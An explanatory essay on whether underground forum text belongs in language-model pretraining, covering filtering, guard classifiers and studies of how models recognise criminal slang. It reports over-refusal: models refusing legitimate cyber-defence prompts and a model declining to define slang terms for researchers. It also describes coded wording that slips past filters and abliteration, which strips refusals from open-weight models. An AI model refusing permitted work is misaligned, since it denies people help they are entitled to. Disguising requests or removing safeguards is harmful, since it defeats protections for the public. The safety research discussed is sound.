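# Should pretraining data include text from underground criminal forums to make language models safer?

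## Underground forums, training data and the question

An underground forum is an online discussion site, on the dark web or the open web, where people trade or discuss illegal goods, services and know-how. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn most of what they know from enormous collections of text, and the people who assemble these collections must decide whether to include posts from such forums. One argument for including them is that a model must have read criminal slang to recognise and refuse harmful requests that use it. The argument against is that the same posts also teach the model how to commit crimes.

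In an invented example, some sellers of counterfeit handbags call the bags umbrellas and call a good copy a dry one. One of them asks a chatbot, "I have forty umbrellas coming in on Friday. How do I word the listing so that regulars know they're dry ones and the site leaves it up?" A keyword filter would not catch this message. A model could recognize the request if it knew the code, which it would have to have learned from text where sellers talk this way. It might also do so from context, since people who sell real umbrellas seldom worry that a marketplace will take the listing down. A model that has worked out what the umbrellas are must still decline to help, which it learns separately. Much of the dispute is about how much knowing the code helps beyond reading the context.

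Argot is the slang and jargon of a group, whether members use it to hide their meaning or to show that they belong. A coded request is a request for harmful help, worded to hide its purpose from outsiders. There is some evidence that wording alone affects whether a model refuses. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned cyber-defence competition, where every request was legitimate. Models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of prompts that meant the same thing without them. A model that reacts to vocabulary this way will frustrate defenders and presumably also help attackers who replace such words with slang, though the study did not test slang.

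### How models learn, and how developers filter

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Developers measure the collection in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives its size as more than 10 trillion tokens, so a forum archive of a billion tokens would be less than 0.01% of it. Post-training follows and shapes the model's behaviour, including when it refuses. Domain adaptation is further training of an existing model on text from one field or community.

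Data filtering means removing chosen documents or words before the model learns from them. The simple methods are keyword matching and blocking whole web domains. The more demanding method is to train a classifier, a small model that scores each page. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse safety techniques, notes that keywords and blocklists work well for removing specific facts, while classifiers can remove abstract concepts or viewpoints. Keyword matching is poorly suited to argot, which can give ordinary words a second meaning. A rule against "umbrella", for example, would mostly remove harmless pages such as weather reports.

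A guard classifier is a separate model that screens requests or answers while the main model is in use and flags the harmful ones. Its owner can retrain it without retraining the main model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how staff spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate allowed from blocked biology, producing new training data from those rules and retraining the classifier. A developer loses this layer of control with an open-weight model, because the parameters are published and anyone can run and retrain the model on their own hardware.

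Precision, recall and F1 measure how well a classifier works. Suppose 80 of 1,000 messages are harmful, and a classifier flags 50 messages, 40 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 40/50, or 0.80. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, is 40/80, or 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.62. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) describes HarmFormer, a web page filter that reached a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85 on harmful pages overall. For illegal activity, the scores were 0.77, 0.75 and 0.76, so it missed a quarter of the harmful pages in that category. Even these scores may be too high, because a prompted GPT-4 model labelled the test pages, and the check of that model against human experts included only 21 harmful pages about illegal activity.

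An ablation compares otherwise identical models trained with and without one ingredient to measure what it contributes. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which documents a large open-weight model, describes a developer's use of ablations in unusual detail. The company tests each proposed data change on a series of small models, with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before applying it to the full model, which has 23 billion. It calculates how much computation the old recipe would have needed to predict held-out text equally well, and treats a difference of under 5% as noise. Because this test mainly measures prediction, it could miss a change in what the model refuses.

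### Three meanings of "include"

People who argue over "including" forum text can mean quite different things by it.

In the weakest sense, including forum text means leaving in whatever a web crawl happens to catch. Mendu and colleagues estimate that 2.1–4.1% of the content in large web collections is toxic across five categories of harm. One of their examples is a guide to buying drugs on the dark web, found on an ordinary website. According to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), most pretraining relies on simple filters for particular web addresses or explicit profanity, which remove only a small amount of harmful content.

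Quality filters could remove most of a developer's forum text even if the developer never decided to exclude it. Reflection AI began with 101 trillion tokens of general English web text and ended with 6.7 trillion after removing near-duplicates, applying rules about features such as document length, and scoring the remaining text with a classifier. The company also found that standard filtering rules would have removed 80–88% of the technical web text it wanted to keep. Rules that remove so much mathematics and code would probably also remove short, misspelt posts in slang.

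In a stronger sense, including forum text means adding forum archives on purpose. Researchers have done this with small specialist models. *The Dark Side of the Language* (2022) recommended dark web material as "really unseen text" for the language models of its day. For *DarkBERT* (2023), researchers crawled the Tor network, which hosts much of the dark web, cleaned the text and trained a RoBERTa-type model on it, which beat existing models on dark web tasks. RoBERTa models analyse text and do not hold conversations, so nobody could test whether DarkBERT refused requests. Developers who add text on purpose must also decide how much the model trains on it. Beam's training went through its code about 2.3 times on average and its multilingual web text less than once, and a developer who valued a forum archive could repeat it in the same way.

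Finally, including the material can mean labeling it or rewriting it first. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored general web text for harm from 0 to 5. A language model then rewrote harmful passages to add context. For example, a page offering a postcard of a 1920 lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The worst texts, scored 4 or 5, became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why. The researchers also inserted a tag beside harmful passages, and when the model was in use, a search procedure steered it away from continuations likely to produce the tag. Together with plain filtering, these measures cut the success rate of attacks on a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 38.8% to 8.4%.

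That is a large drop, but it comes from general web text and from all the measures combined. Criminal slang would make the rewriting harder. A model can't explain "umbrellas" if it doesn't know that the word means "counterfeit handbags", and if it does know, it may replace the slang with the plain meaning, which removes the word the exercise was supposed to teach.

### What developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the removal of illegal content as one of the topics the summary covers. OpenAI's brief answer is that its measures "may include automated filtering, keyword-based rules, hash-matching, and model-based classifiers" (hash-matching compares files with a list of known illegal ones). The equivalent passage in Anthropic's *Public Summary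 of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, is a single sentence about "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". Neither document names a forum. OpenAI mentions only one outside list of bad sites, the US Trade Representative's list of notorious markets for counterfeiting and piracy, which it uses to exclude persistent copyright infringers.

The companies' own safety documents add little. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model mentions "deduplication and classification". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering. Elsewhere it attributes part of the model's better alignment to the composition of the pretraining data, but doesn't describe what changed. Slightly more information is available on weapons. Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*, quotes OpenAI's account of filtering hazardous biosecurity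 knowledge out of an open-weight model's data, reusing its GPT-4o filters. She also quotes Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI on what the big laboratories reveal about pretraining: "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything." Reflection AI discloses more about its pipeline as a whole, but its safety filtering so far covers adult content and personal data, and it has yet to add filters for specific harms.

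Outside graders have not rated the summaries highly. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an Irish research group's scoreboard, had found 80 of the European summaries by December 2026 and listed 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. It gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. When enforcement began that August, the group reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template asks for them.

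OpenAI and Anthropic both say that their crawlers do not access password-protected pages, which excludes forums that show their threads only to members. Both companies also use Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and private datasets from third parties they do not name. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether forum archives are already in the training data of these companies' models.

### The case for inclusion

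The argument for putting forum text into pretraining runs through five premises.

1. Coded requests use language that ordinary text does not teach.
2. Exposure to that language in training improves recognition, that is, telling that a text refers to something illicit or harmful.
3. Better recognition yields better refusals.
4. The added misuse is smaller than the protection gained.
5. No cheaper or safer substitute would give the same protection.

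The argument needs all five premises. If news reports, court records and published glossaries already explain the slang, premise 1 fails and forum archives would add little. Premise 3 can fail even when the first two hold, because a model may understand a request and answer it anyway.

Premise 4 is a comparison, and it helps to write it out. Let N be the number of harmful coded requests that a model receives, r the rise in the share it refuses once it has read the forums, and h the harm that each extra refusal prevents. On the other side, let M be the number of occasions on which someone gets forum-derived help out of the model anyway, and u the marginal uplift on each occasion: the extra ability to do harm that the person gains beyond what other available sources already give, here measured as harm. The premise is then

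N × r × h > M × u

The term h is easy to overestimate, because a refusal prevents harm only if the answer would have been useful, and a model that does not understand a request often cannot help much with it. Someone who asks how to make a drug, using a street name the model does not know, is likely to get nonsense. But advice on wording a listing helps the handbag seller whether or not the model knows what the umbrellas are. Exposure to forums therefore protects most where useful help does not depend on understanding the code. Where help does depend on it, exposure creates some of the danger that the refusal then has to prevent.

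The comparison shifts further for open-weight models, because users can remove their refusals. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) tested models after abliteration, an edit to a model's internals that suppresses refusing, and found that they generally refused fewer harmful prompts. Models whose pretraining had combined filtering, rewriting, tags and refusal dialogues were less affected. When a user succeeds in removing refusals, r drops towards zero while u stays the same.

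Opponents of inclusion can accept the first three premises. They reject premise 4 because they think a model trained on the forums learns how to commit the crimes as well as the slang, and premise 5 because they think a developer can get the recognition another way, for instance by teaching the slang to a guard classifier but not to the main model. Either objection is enough to defeat the argument. If only premise 5 is false, forum text is unnecessary, but if premise 4 is false, adding it makes the model less safe.

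The obvious way to settle this question is an ablation that trains general-purpose models with and without underground forum text, then measures both refusal and misuse. Searches in December 2026 found no such experiment. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) came closest in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained small models on mixtures containing 0% to 25% text from 4chan, an anonymous message board known for abuse. However, they measured toxic language, which is very different from help with fraud. Maini and colleagues did measure resistance to harmful requests, but their material was general web text. *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums* (2026) applies open-weight models to underground forums to gather threat intelligence, and does not study the effect of including forum text in pretraining.

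Cost is probably not the whole explanation for the gap. Li and colleagues trained each of their 4chan models in less than 12 hours on 16 graphics processors, and many university groups could do a similar run with a forum archive in place of 4chan. A model with a billion parameters can show whether exposure helps it recognise slang, but it is too weak to be much use to a criminal, whatever its training data. Testing the effect on misuse would require a far larger model and a developer willing to train it on forum text deliberately.

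## What forum text contains and how its coded language works

Most posts on underground forums are comments on other posts. In *Automatically identifying the function and intent of posts in underground forums*, Caines, Pastrana and colleagues (2018) labelled 6,751 posts from CrimeBB, the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of such forums. Comments made up 71.4% of the posts, requests for information 19.5%, offers of goods or services 5.7% and requests for goods or services 2.0%. Only 44 posts (0.7%) were tutorials. Just 0.5% were labelled as purely social, but the comments probably include a good deal of idle talk. The researchers also labelled each author's intent, giving "nice design BTW" as an example of a positive post. Of the intent labels, 2.9% were for vouching for someone's product or service, 1.8% for trying to keep order in a discussion and 1.0% for aggression.

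The figure for tutorials probably understates how much of the text is instruction, because it counts posts and a language model learns from words. If each tutorial ran to 1,500 words and every other post averaged 30, the 44 tutorials would make up about a quarter of the sample's text. These lengths are invented, and a developer considering a forum archive would need the real ones.

Ricaldi, Allodi and colleagues (2026), in *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web*, studied millions of saved copies of English-language pages from 25,065 dark web sites, including sites other than forums, collected between 2020 and 2026. They grouped the pages by topic and the topics into four families. Community matters accounted for 47.4% of the material, transactions for 20.6%, infrastructure such as hosting for 13.7% and illicit products for 6.8%. The community share includes less conversation than its name suggests,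 since a third of it is a topic labelled "Torrents and Files". Discussion of members' reputations still made up 13.8% of all the material, more than all the product topics combined.

### Differences between forums and languages

HackForums, a large English-language hacking forum on the open web, supplies much of the data in this field. According to *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), it has moved away from technical topics towards get-rich-quick schemes, currency trading, fraud and technology for stalking, and most of its users are not provably involved in any crime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) describes the older culture of such communities as something like a craft. Novices, known as "skids", began with other people's tools, which they barely understood, and picked up skills around a small elite. Later, many customers stopped buying tools and paid for finished services. Archives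 of the same site from 2010 and 2025 would therefore teach a model different things.

What members discuss also varies by language. In *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026) studied an invite-only forum where members write in Russian and English. They took the titles and first posts of 156,348 threads, translated the Russian, and grouped paragraphs with similar meanings into topics. About 80% of the paragraphs were Russian. The researchers found 539 closely matching pairs of Russian and English topics, but 306 of the 1,667 Russian topics and 127 of the 658 English ones had no counterpart in the other language. Some of the unmatched topics were only lists of television series or bands, but others were more serious. Russian speakers had instructions for getting past the password on a computer's BIOS, the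 software that starts the machine, while the only English thread about BIOS hacking was a request for help. Russian speakers also had advice on handling police questioning.

An English-only archive would miss that material, and so would a web crawler that stays out of members-only pages. The researchers used a crawler that imitated a human reader.

In *Lost in Translation*, Mischinger, Hughes and colleagues (2025) labelled posts from German and Spanish forums by type of crime. Currency exchange accounted for 352 of the 377 labels in the German test sample. The Spanish sample was mostly about access to other people's systems (157 labels) and attacks that knock websites offline (107). The difference probably reflects which forums the archive happened to hold more than it reflects German and Spanish crime. A developer who adds "forum text" could therefore be adding thousands of posts about swapping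 one digital currency for another.

### Trade on Telegram

Much of the trade now takes place on the messaging app Telegram. Ricaldi, Marjanov and colleagues collected 1,116,071 messages from 167 communities, dating from January 2023 to March 2025, and sorted the communities by what they mainly offered (*Uncovering the Trust Signals Supporting Telegram's Cybercrime Economy*, 2025).

| Main offering | Communities | Messages |
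|---|---|---|
| Fraud tools | 55 | 474,231 |
| Personal data | 36 | 114,574 |
| Tools for cyberattacks | 35 | 220,363 |
| Digital piracy | 23 | 64,295 |
| Infrastructure | 11 | 209,803 |
| Tutorials | 7 | 32,805 |

The study shows that people trade differently on Telegram and on forums. Earlier researchers had counted 28 ways in which forums help strangers trust each other, and the study found only 11 on Telegram. These include vouching, free samples, warranties and escrow, where a third party holds the money until the goods arrive. The study does not measure how many traders have left the forums. The researchers began with 30 groups, found through mentions on three cybercrime forums and Telegram's own search, and followed links from there, so their sample leans towards communities with ties to forums. A training set built from forums alone would miss the trade on Telegram and any vocabulary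 that has grown up around it.

Instruction is also much more common in some places than in others. *DarkGram* (Roy, Vafa and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,541 posts in Telegram channels that shared hacking tools and training, and found detailed step-by-step instructions in 39% of them. More than half of those posts linked to YouTube, so a text crawler would have collected the link but not the content of the video.

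### Four kinds of coded term

Newly coined words are the easiest coded terms to notice because outsiders can see that they are unfamiliar. "Ewhoring", for example, is a fraud in which someone uses stolen or shared sexual images to sell victims a fake virtual encounter. If people use a coined word often enough, the surrounding text usually gives a fair idea of what it means.

Ordinary words with a second meaning are harder to notice. A "rat" on a hacking forum is a remote access trojan, malware that lets someone control another person's computer. On Silk Road, a former drug market, "popcorn" could mean marijuana. Readers can recognize these uses because the normal meaning doesn't fit the context, as when a post explains how to install a rat.

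Acronyms and abbreviations include "ccs" for credit cards and "fud" for "fully undetectable", which sellers say of malware that antivirus programs miss. Context can show what sort of thing an acronym refers to but seldom what the letters stand for. ("Rat" belongs here as well, which is part of why it stuck.)

Finally, two people can invent a term for a single exchange. If they agree that "the blue folder" means a stolen passport, no archive will contain that use, so training on forum text cannot teach it. A reader has only the message itself, though an odd detail, such as the folder needing a new photograph, may suggest that the term is coded.

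Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Reading Thieves' Cant*, identified 3,462 innocent-looking terms on four underground forums. Abbreviations and acronyms were by far the largest group they could classify, with 910 terms. They also counted 132 personal names, 109 places, 102 animals and just 31 foods, so food words like "popcorn" are not typical.

### Finding jargon by comparing contexts

Researchers find such terms by comparing the company a word keeps inside a forum with the company it keeps elsewhere. Seyler and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Dark Jargon Interpretation in Underground Forums*, treat the task as matching each "dark" word to a "clean" word with no hidden meaning. For every word in the forum, they work out how often each other word appears near it, which gives a probability distribution. They do the same for words in ordinary text, here posts from Reddit, a general discussion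 site. Then they look for the clean word whose distribution is closest. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for distributions P and Q over context words c is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(c) × ln(P(c) / Q(c))

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

The counterfeit handbags that sellers call umbrellas show how this works. Suppose only three context words matter, and that the words near "umbrella" on the sellers' forum are "stitching" (50%), "shipping" (40%) and "rain" (10%). In ordinary text, those shares are 5%, 5% and 90% near "umbrella", and 50%, 45% and 5% near "handbag". The forum's "umbrella" then has a divergence of 1.76 from the ordinary "umbrella" but only 0.02 from "handbag". The method would pick "handbag" even if no one on the forum had explained the code. In the real data, it matched "rat" to "malware".

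Yuan and colleagues use a neural network that turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its contexts, so that words used alike get similar vectors. Training one network on the forum and another on ordinary text produces vectors that can't be compared directly, because training begins from random numbers. When the researchers trained the standard network twice on the same text, the two vectors for a word had an average similarity of only 0.49, where 1 is identical. They instead trained a single network that gives each word two inputs, one for the forum and one for ordinary text, but shares everything after that. When they used the same text for both inputs, the average similarity was 0.98.

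The program then compares how a word is used on Silk Road and Reddit, and on Reddit and Wikipedia. A word is probably jargon if its meaning changes on the underground forum but stays roughly the same across the two ordinary collections. For "popcorn", the similarity was 0.256 between Silk Road and Reddit and 0.474 between Reddit and Wikipedia. The Wikipedia comparison filters out words that are used unusually on Reddit itself, such as "damage", which Redditors mostly use about computer games. A classifier trained on word-and-category pairs such as "queen" and "woman" then predicts the jargon word's category, starting with broad ones such as "drug" or "software" and moving to narrower ones. It gave a 93% probability that "popcorn" meant marijuana.

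The program found 598 of 774 terms that the researchers already knew, a recall of 77%. When they checked 200 of its other finds by hand, 182 were real, a precision of 91%. The program ignores any word that appears in fewer than 20 distinct contexts, so it cannot find improvised terms or terms that a small group has only just started to use.

A model may not need the forums to learn what these methods uncover. The Russian-English study picked out terms such as "hvnc", a hidden remote-control function in some malware, and "lockbit", a type of ransomware. It then confirmed their meanings from public sources, so a model could have learned the same words from ordinary web text. Drug slang is a stronger reason to include forum text. Yuan and colleagues found 736 drug terms, of which 692 were missing from the US Drug Enforcement Administration's published list. Other public pages may explain some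 of them, since several are names of cannabis varieties that enthusiasts discuss openly.

### Concealment and trust

Some criminal jargon consists of product names rather than words chosen to hide meaning. Yuan and colleagues build the common assumption that criminals use jargon for concealment into their definition of the term, but their own examples do not fit it very well. One Silk Road seller offered "blueberry" and "NYC Diesel" in a sentence that began with the word "strains", on a site that existed to sell drugs. "Athena" is the name of a piece of malware. On Reddit, where there is more reason to hide, the researchers found 675 threads related to crime and report that 48.3% of those with jargon never included the plain word for the thing. They take this as evidence of concealment. But about half of the threads with jargon did include the plain word, and leaving it out need not be an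 attempt to hide anything, since readers may already know what the name refers to.

Hughes, Caines and Hutchings (2023), in *Argot as a Trust Signal*, propose that slang also helps traders judge whom to trust. Traders on a forum are anonymous, cannot go to court, and may be dealing with a swindler or a police officer. They need signals that are easy for a genuine member to give and hard for an impostor to fake, such as fluent slang. Slang should be most useful to newcomers, who need a reputation before anyone will trade with them but can only earn one by trading.

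The researchers tested this on 42 million HackForums posts by more than 630,000 members. Three experts marked which of 500 common forum words were argot, and agreed only moderately. The researchers then trained a classifier on the differences between each word's vector on the forum and its vector in general web text, adding data from Urban Dictionary, a public slang site. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.703, against 0.654 for a version of Seyler and colleagues' method. The researchers used the resulting word list to count each member's argot per 1,000 words. They compared this rate with the reputation votes the member had received from other members before 2017, when administrators reset the reputation system because of abuse.

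The paper reports a strong negative correlation between argot use and reputation across 29,141 members. However, it prints the coefficient, Kendall's tau-b, as 0.740 with no minus sign. The coefficient for a second test, which covered 6,159 members and used completed trades instead of votes, also has no minus sign (0.699). If the true value in the first test is −0.740, then, ignoring ties, the member who used more argot had the lower reputation in about 87% of pairs. That relationship is surprisingly strong, given that the classifier was wrong about more than a quarter of the words in its final test.

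The changes over time are more persuasive. Among members active for one to two years, a group of 2,780 used a lot of argot at first and cut back sharply within five months, while their reputations rose. Some of the most committed members, who posted every month for two years, showed the same pattern. This is what one would expect if members use slang as a substitute for reputation until they earn one. Most members did not show this pattern, however, and the largest group of committed members used argot at a steady rate throughout. The researchers also leave open whether argot or reputation comes first. Newcomers might spend their early months in sections full of tool names and then move on to other subjects.

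If forum members use coded language largely to show that they belong, the case for including forum text in pretraining data is weaker than it looks. Forum archives record how insiders talk to each other, often on sites where nobody needs to hide the subject. Someone who types a coded request into a chatbot has no one to impress and may be trying to get past a filter. People who habitually say "rat" will probably say it to a chatbot too, but someone who wants to hide a request would do better to invent a word than to use one that thousands of forum members already know.

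### How quickly terms change

Archived forum text also goes out of date. Yuan and colleagues found that an average of about 25 new terms a month appeared on HackForums between 2008 and 2015. If that pace still held, a model whose forum text ended 18 months ago would lack some 450 terms from that forum alone. Many of those might be rare, and old terms can last. For example, "ccs" was in use in 2008 and still current in 2016. Other terms fall out of use but stay on official lists. The Drug Enforcement Administration listed "car" as a word for cocaine, but Yuan and colleagues said in a talk about their work that nobody uses it any more.

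Forum topics change much more slowly than the words used to discuss them. In the dark web study covering 2020 to 2026, the median topic lasted the whole period. A model trained on an old archive would therefore still recognize what people on forums discuss, but would miss some of their current wording. Classifiers have the same problem, and Hughes and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors lost accuracy as a forum's vocabulary shifted. The suggested remedy was to label new posts and retrain, which is practical for a small classifier. Researchers have also built tools to spot new terms. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Three Paper Thursday* (2020), a post on a Cambridge security blog, describes one that uses word statistics and must be tuned to avoid giving users too many warnings.

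### Vocabulary, social context and know-how

A model could learn vocabulary, social context and practical know-how from this text, but a single post often contains only some of these. One post in Yuan and colleagues' data begins "My fav is slayers new rat" and goes on to say that the program is open source. A model could learn from it that a rat is software, but not how to build or use one. Another reads "I vouch for this user he crypted my athena code". It shows how members recommend each other and that "crypting" is something one person does to another's malware, but not how crypting is done. The Russian guide to BIOS passwords, by contrast, is a set of instructions that someone could write almost entirely in ordinary technical language.

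A developer could therefore try to keep the conversation and drop the tutorials. Caines and colleagues labelled their posts to train software that sorts other posts automatically, so tools for a first attempt exist. The separation would be imperfect, though, because nearly a fifth of their posts were requests for information, and a reply that supplies the missing step of an attack may well be classed as a comment rather than a tutorial.

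## Whether exposure helps models recognise coded language

A model trained on forum text will pick up some of the slang in it. Premises 1 and 2 of the case for inclusion are stronger. They are that ordinary text does not teach this language, and that a model that has read the forums recognises coded messages better than one that has not. Some researchers test this by comparing models trained on underground text with models that were not. Others keep the model the same and change the message or the prompt, to find out how much the model needs to have known beforehand. The training experiments mostly favour exposure, but nearly all of them use small models. In the large models that people talk to, recognition depends heavily on context.

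### Small models trained on underground text

*DarkBERT* (2023) is the best-known training experiment. Its developers followed links from lists of known dark web addresses and collected about 6.1 million English pages. They removed duplicates and pages with almost no content, balanced the topics, and replaced email addresses and other identifying details with placeholders, which left 5.2 gigabytes of text. They then trained RoBERTa, a model already trained on ordinary English, on this text for about 15 days, so the experiment was domain adaptation rather than pretraining from scratch.

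They compared the result with plain RoBERTa and with BERT, an older model of the same kind. All three are encoders, small models that turn text into numbers for a classifier to use. The F1 scores were:

| Task | BERT (better version) | RoBERTa | DarkBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting pages by activity, newer dataset | 0.928 | 0.933 | 0.943 |
| Sorting pages by activity, older dataset | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.800 |
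| Spotting ransomware leak sites | 0.708 | 0.443 | 0.841 |
| Spotting noteworthy forum threads | 0.288 | 0.187 | 0.542 |

Dark web training hardly helped with sorting pages, and all the models did about equally well on drugs, electronics and gambling. The gains were large for detecting leak sites, where ransomware gangs publish stolen files to put pressure on their victims, and "noteworthy" threads, which are those a security analyst would want to see, such as offers of company data or new malware. But RoBERTa did far worse than BERT on these two tasks, which is odd because neither had trained on the dark web. With only 105 leak pages and 249 noteworthy threads to learn from, RoBERTa may have failed to learn the tasks, in which case the gap between it and DarkBERT exaggerates what the dark web text contributed. DarkBERT still scored 0.13 and 0.25 higher than BERT, but it missed more than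 half of the noteworthy threads.

Neither of those tasks directly tests knowledge of slang. Another test came closer, by having DarkBERT guess the hidden word "MDMA" in an advertisement for Dutch MDMA pills stamped with a fashion brand's logo. Its suggestions included "pills", "oxy" and "champagne", which is a drug name on the dark web. Another model, trained further on Reddit's drug forums, suggested "singer" and "sculptor", presumably because "Dutch" so often comes before an occupation. Results over a larger set of sentences were mixed. A larger share of DarkBERT's top 10 suggestions were right (60% against 40%), but a smaller share of its top 50 were (42% against 52%). Suggestions were checked against the US Drug Enforcement Administration's slang list, which lacks dark web names such as "champagne", so some of the slang DarkBERT had learned was counted as wrong.

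*Covering Cracks in Content Moderation* (Song, Jang and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison. It tests ways of finding drug slang in sentences from Reddit and from the discussion forum attached to Silk Road. One method covers a word and has BERT guess what belongs there. If any of 46 plain drug names, such as "cocaine", is among the most likely guesses, the method marks the covered word as slang. With standard BERT, the method's F1 was 0.38 on Reddit and 0.33 on Silk Road. These scores rose to 0.56 and 0.60 after the researchers trained BERT further on text from the same forum. On Reddit, almost all of the improvement was in recall, which doubled from 0.30 to 0.61. This comparison is about as close as published work comes to an ablation of forum text, and it supports premise 2 for a model of this size.

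Extra training on forum text helped the study's main product, a detector called JEDIS, much less. JEDIS learns from sentences in which the word in question is masked, so it has to classify the word from its context. A second component does use the word itself, but it counts for at most a tenth of the decision. JEDIS scored 0.64 on Reddit and 0.63 on Silk Road, compared with 0.61 and 0.58 without the extra training. Both versions of the classifier learned from hundreds of thousands of forum sentences, so the lower scores don't show how a model with no exposure to forums would perform. They do suggest that the benefit of exposure levels off.

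How much text would be enough? When Song and colleagues cut the sentences with known drug names from 329,573 to 46,325 at random, the F1 on Reddit slipped only from 0.64 to 0.61. When they kept the same number but chose sentences whose context pointed clearly to drugs, it dropped to 0.41, because the detector then missed most of the slang in vaguer sentences. Tidy examples of the sort a news report might supply may therefore be a poor substitute for the way people really talk. The untidy text need not come from an underground forum, though. A detector trained on Reddit scored 0.56 on Silk Road, compared with 0.63 for one trained on Silk Road itself. (Some of the Reddit sections were about darknet markets, so the two sources were not strangers.)

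Extremist forums are a useful analogy because their members also coin words quickly. For *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues gathered 19.4 million posts from Incels, a misogynist forum, and Stormfront, a white supremacist one. They took an encoder already trained on social media text, trained it further on these posts, and tested it on a separate collection of radical posts, mostly jihadist and alt-right. The largest gain was in grading how radical a post is, where macro-F1 (F1 averaged over the categories) rose 5.2 points, from 0.569 to 0.621.

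That gain came from the incel posts alone. The Stormfront posts, which ought to be closer to alt-right material, raised the same score by only 2.1 points. They lowered the score by 0.9 points in one version of another task, judging how urgently a post called for action. Incel slang is of little use for decoding jihadist posts, so the model had probably learned something more general, perhaps how people write when they are angry and among friends. A model could learn that from many sources besides criminal forums. Matching the content did seem to matter for hate speech, where Stormfront text helped the model recognise abuse of immigrants and incel text helped it recognise abuse of women.

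### Examples in the prompt

The extremist study also contains some of the best evidence that a large model can interpret coded language without the training. The researchers asked Llama-3.3, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, to define 300 terms from each forum, and experts on the two communities marked the answers. The model got 44.7% of the incel terms right with the barest prompt, which contained only the term and an explanation of what in-group language is. It got 90.3% right with the fullest prompt, which also named the forum and its ideology, gave detailed instructions and quoted ten posts that used the term.

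The two prompts differ in several ways, so the ten posts cannot account for all of the difference in results. But de Kock and colleagues also tested the detailed instructions without any posts, and adding ten improved the results substantially. A few of the failures with the bare prompt were refusals rather than misunderstandings. The model declined to define the word because it was hate speech, which it seldom did once the prompt mentioned research.

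Stormfront's vocabulary was harder. One post helped a good deal, but ten added little more, and the model ended at 73.5%. The researchers suspect that the forum's acronyms and symbols were the reason. "KLASP", for example, is a Ku Klux Klan sign-off that stands for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama's guess, "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", was reasonable, since nothing in a post signed "KLASP" reveals what the letters mean. Context can also mislead. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts quoted for it were about helicopters.

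Incel words, by contrast, often share parts. Of the 1,401 terms that the experts confirmed, 570 contain one of seven parts, such as "-cel" or "-maxx". These shared parts made the words easier for models to spot but no easier to define, and Llama sometimes linked "-cel" to excelling.

Ten posts are far more than a chatbot usually gets. Somebody has to collect them, notice the term and arrange for the model to see them when a user types it. The experiment therefore still depends on forum text, but supplies it in the prompt instead of the training data. This difference matters to a developer, who can update or withdraw a prompt in minutes. A glossary or a guard classifier might also serve the same purpose.

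### Taking the slang away

More often, a chatbot encounters an unfamiliar term in one short message with nothing to explain it. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) created a very similar situation in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*. They chose eight slang terms for opioids that also have innocent meanings, including "smack" (heroin), "blues" (oxycodone) and "fenty", which can mean fentanyl or a make-up brand. For each term they found ten tweets about opioids and ten about something else, 160 in all. They then replaced the slang term in every tweet with the name of a Pokémon, a creature from the Nintendo games. A tweet about running out of blues might become a tweet about running out of Pikachu. Because the harmless tweets were changed too, the odd name did not show whether a tweet was about opioids.

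Four commercial models (GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) classified tweets by whether they concerned opioids. With the original wording, their accuracy ranged from 0.900 to 1.000 and their F1 from 0.889 to 1.000, which implies that each model found at least 64 of the 80 opioid tweets. With the Pokémon names, average precision was 0.981 and average recall 0.587, so a typical model found 47 of the 80 and wrongly flagged about one other tweet. Used as a simple filter, the Drug Enforcement Administration's word list caught 95% of the opioid tweets with the original wording and 10% with the Pokémon names.

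So the models could identify more than half of the opioid tweets from the surrounding words, even though no training data could have taught them that a Pokémon name refers to a painkiller. The slang still helped, since without it the models found 17 to 33 fewer of the 80 tweets on average, depending on how many they had found with it.

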